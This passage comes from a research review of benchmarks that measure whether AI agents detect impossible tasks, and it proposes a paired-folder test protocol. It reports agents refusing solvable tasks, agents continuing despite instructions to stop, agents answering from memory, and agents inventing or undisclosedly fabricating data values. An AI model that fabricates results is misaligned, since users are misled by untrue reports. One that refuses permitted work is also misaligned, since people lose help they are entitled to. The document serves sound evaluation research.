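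*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) gives the main argument for impossible tasks, which is that any reported success must come from an unintended shortcut. This makes them good for detecting fabrication. But SciIntegrity-Bench has no solvable versions of its scenarios, so an agent that immediately quit every task would avoid every misconduct verdict. Rerunning the maintenance task with real rows in the sensor file would show whether a model that declines to analyse the empty file can analyse a full one.

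### Removing what every solution needs

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) present FeasiGen, a method that makes existing agent tasks impossible by removing tools. It needs tasks with a fixed list of tools, such as functions for finding a customer or changing a booking. Three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) first attempt each task. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of tools that they used in their successful runs and T is the full list, the method finds the tools common to all of them and removes them:

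C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃, and the new list is T without C.

The idea also works with files. Suppose three agents correctly report how many credits Anna Bianchi has earned. All three open the Enrolments and Courses files, and one also opens Teachers by mistake. The method would remove Enrolments and Courses, which all three opened, and leave Teachers. But the task is still answerable if the folder also has a transcript that lists her total and that no agent used. And if one agent used only the transcript, the three runs have no file in common, so the method removes nothing, even though removing both Courses and the transcript would make the task impossible.

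Cheng and colleagues built 1,036 impossible tasks from 2,327 originals in this way. Two annotators checked 283 of them and confirmed 94.7% as impossible. Of the 15 tasks they did not confirm, 8 had another tool that could do the same job, and in 2 the user's request already contained the information that the removed tool would have looked up.

In the test, the prompt instructed every model to check first whether the task was feasible, to reply "STOP" if a required tool was missing, and not to try workarounds. Averaged over the four source datasets, GPT-5.5 still carried on with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 54.6% and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%. Carrying on used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early.

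The models also attempted the original tasks as a control, and GPT-5.5 completed 51.1% of them on average, compared with 59.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But these rates don't separate unnecessary stops from failed attempts, so GPT-5.5 may stop more readily. The method keeps only tasks that all three construction models completed, which was 184 of 209 (88%) for API-Bank, one of the source datasets. In the later test, however, GPT-5.5 completed only 45.9% of API-Bank's original tasks. Either the two stages used different standards of success, or the instruction to stop made the model give up on tasks it could do. Running the original tasks with and without that instruction would show which explanation is right.

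Splitting the work between a planning model and an executing model seemed to help a great deal. When Qwen3.5-122B planned and GPT-OSS-120B executed, the pair carried on with only 2.6% of impossible tasks, compared with 57.8% for Qwen3.5-122B alone. However, Cheng and colleagues tested these pairs only on impossible tasks, where a planner that always outputs "STOP" would get a perfect score.

Cheng and colleagues also checked whether models answered from memory. In 91 of 100 cases where a model carried on, it answered without any of the required tools, and they suspect that the models had seen these public tasks in training. They present their counts as tasks completed correctly despite the missing tools, but each model's count equals the number of tasks on which it carried on, so the counts don't show how many answers were right.

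### Agent tests that mix solvable and unsolvable tasks

Some data-agent benchmarks leave unanswerable questions out entirely. In the one presented in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), every query has a single fixed answer. An early test with a good balance is Krechetova and Kochedykov's *GeoBenchX* (2025), which has 104 solvable and 98 unsolvable tasks about maps and geographic data. Every agent got the same rules on when to reject a task and a special tool for doing so. The results for some of the models of that time show a clear trade-off:

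| Model | Unsolvable tasks rejected | Solvable tasks solved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 76% | 21% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 44% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 46% | 43% | 44.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 37% | 53% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14% | 50% | 32% |

An agent that rejected every task would average at least 50%, and only one of the seven models tested, GPT-4o, did better. If the benchmark had included only one kind of task, either o3-mini or a Claude model would have ranked first.

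Although the tasks are balanced overall, an agent could often guess from the type of task whether it is solvable. Only 6 of the 36 simplest mapping tasks were unsolvable, compared with 41 of the 54 tasks about heatmaps and contour lines, so an agent could do well by rejecting every request for a heatmap. Similarly, 10 of the 26 desktop tasks for an image editor in *AnyAct* (2026) are infeasible, compared with 1 of the 47 for a spreadsheet program.

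*GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues, 2026) takes the rejection tool and three other operations from GeoBenchX, but replaces GeoBenchX's AI judges with fixed checks on the tools called and the text of the answer. It also adds a realistic trap by including seven map layers that an agent can display but not analyse, so the data seem available when someone asks for statistics. However, only 6 of the 103 tasks are in the deliberately unsolvable category, so an agent that never rejects anything loses at most about 6 points on them.

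Matched pairs avoid most of these problems. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks where the agent should act with tasks where it should abstain that differ only by small edits. The edit changes the data in 63 pairs (24%). Instructions for the two kinds of task average 308 and 310 characters, so an agent can infer very little from their length about whether to abstain.

### A protocol for an agent test

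The following steps apply these lessons to a folder of files from the university database.

1. **Build the folders in pairs.** One folder contains everything needed to answer the question. The other is identical except for one change, such as a deleted credits column, a file with headings but no rows, or last year's file in place of this year's. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) uses decoys of this last kind, including a dataset labelled as covering six months that holds only two weeks. File names and accompanying notes should match wherever the change allows.
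2. **Check both versions.** At least one agent or person should solve the complete version with the tools provided. Several agents and a person should then try to solve the altered one.
3. **Use one clause for all tasks.** A neutral clause like the one for the university database works here too, with an added request to list the files checked. The agent should be able to finish normally whether it answers or abstains. A ban on simulated data is also reasonable if every task has it, but the builder should leave it out when measuring how often agents invent data on their own.
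4. **Search for leaks.** Look for the answer in every other file, including notes, logs, saved results, PDFs and hidden folders. Then run the agents with the question and no files, to see whether they can recall or guess the answer. With public data, the builder can also change the values in the complete version, for instance from 9 credits to 7, so that an agent that answers 9 can't have computed it from the file.
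5. **Isolate the runs.** Start each run in a fresh environment without network access, memory of other tasks or access to the other folder in the pair.
6. **Save the whole record.** This includes the files that the agent opened, its code and commands, their output, and every file that it created. Count crashes and timeouts separately from abstentions.
7. **Trace every reported value to its source.** A program can flag random-number generators, typed-in tables and values that appear in no output. A person should then decide what happened, because Yang and colleagues got less than 85% accuracy when they tried to automate their grading, even with the full record and a checklist.

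The record can change how a response should count:

| What the record shows | How to treat it |
|---|---|
| The agent computed the requested value from the supplied files | If this was the altered folder, recheck the label |
| The agent copied the value from another document | Remove the leak and run the pair again |
| The value is real but belongs to something else, such as the Advanced Databases course | Wrong or invented answer, recorded as a mix-up |
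| No file or output contains the value | Invented answer, or recall from memory |
| The agent generated data and said so next to the result | Disclosed substitute, counted separately |
| The agent generated data and didn't say so | Undisclosed fabrication |
| The agent abstained without opening the relevant file | Abstention without evidence, even if the label agrees |

*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by research agents, distinguishes numbers that an agent never produced from numbers that it produced but attached to the wrong experiment or measure. The row for mix-ups is based on this distinction. The two errors need different remedies, because better labelling of intermediate results might prevent a mix-up but won't stop an agent from inventing numbers when a file is empty.
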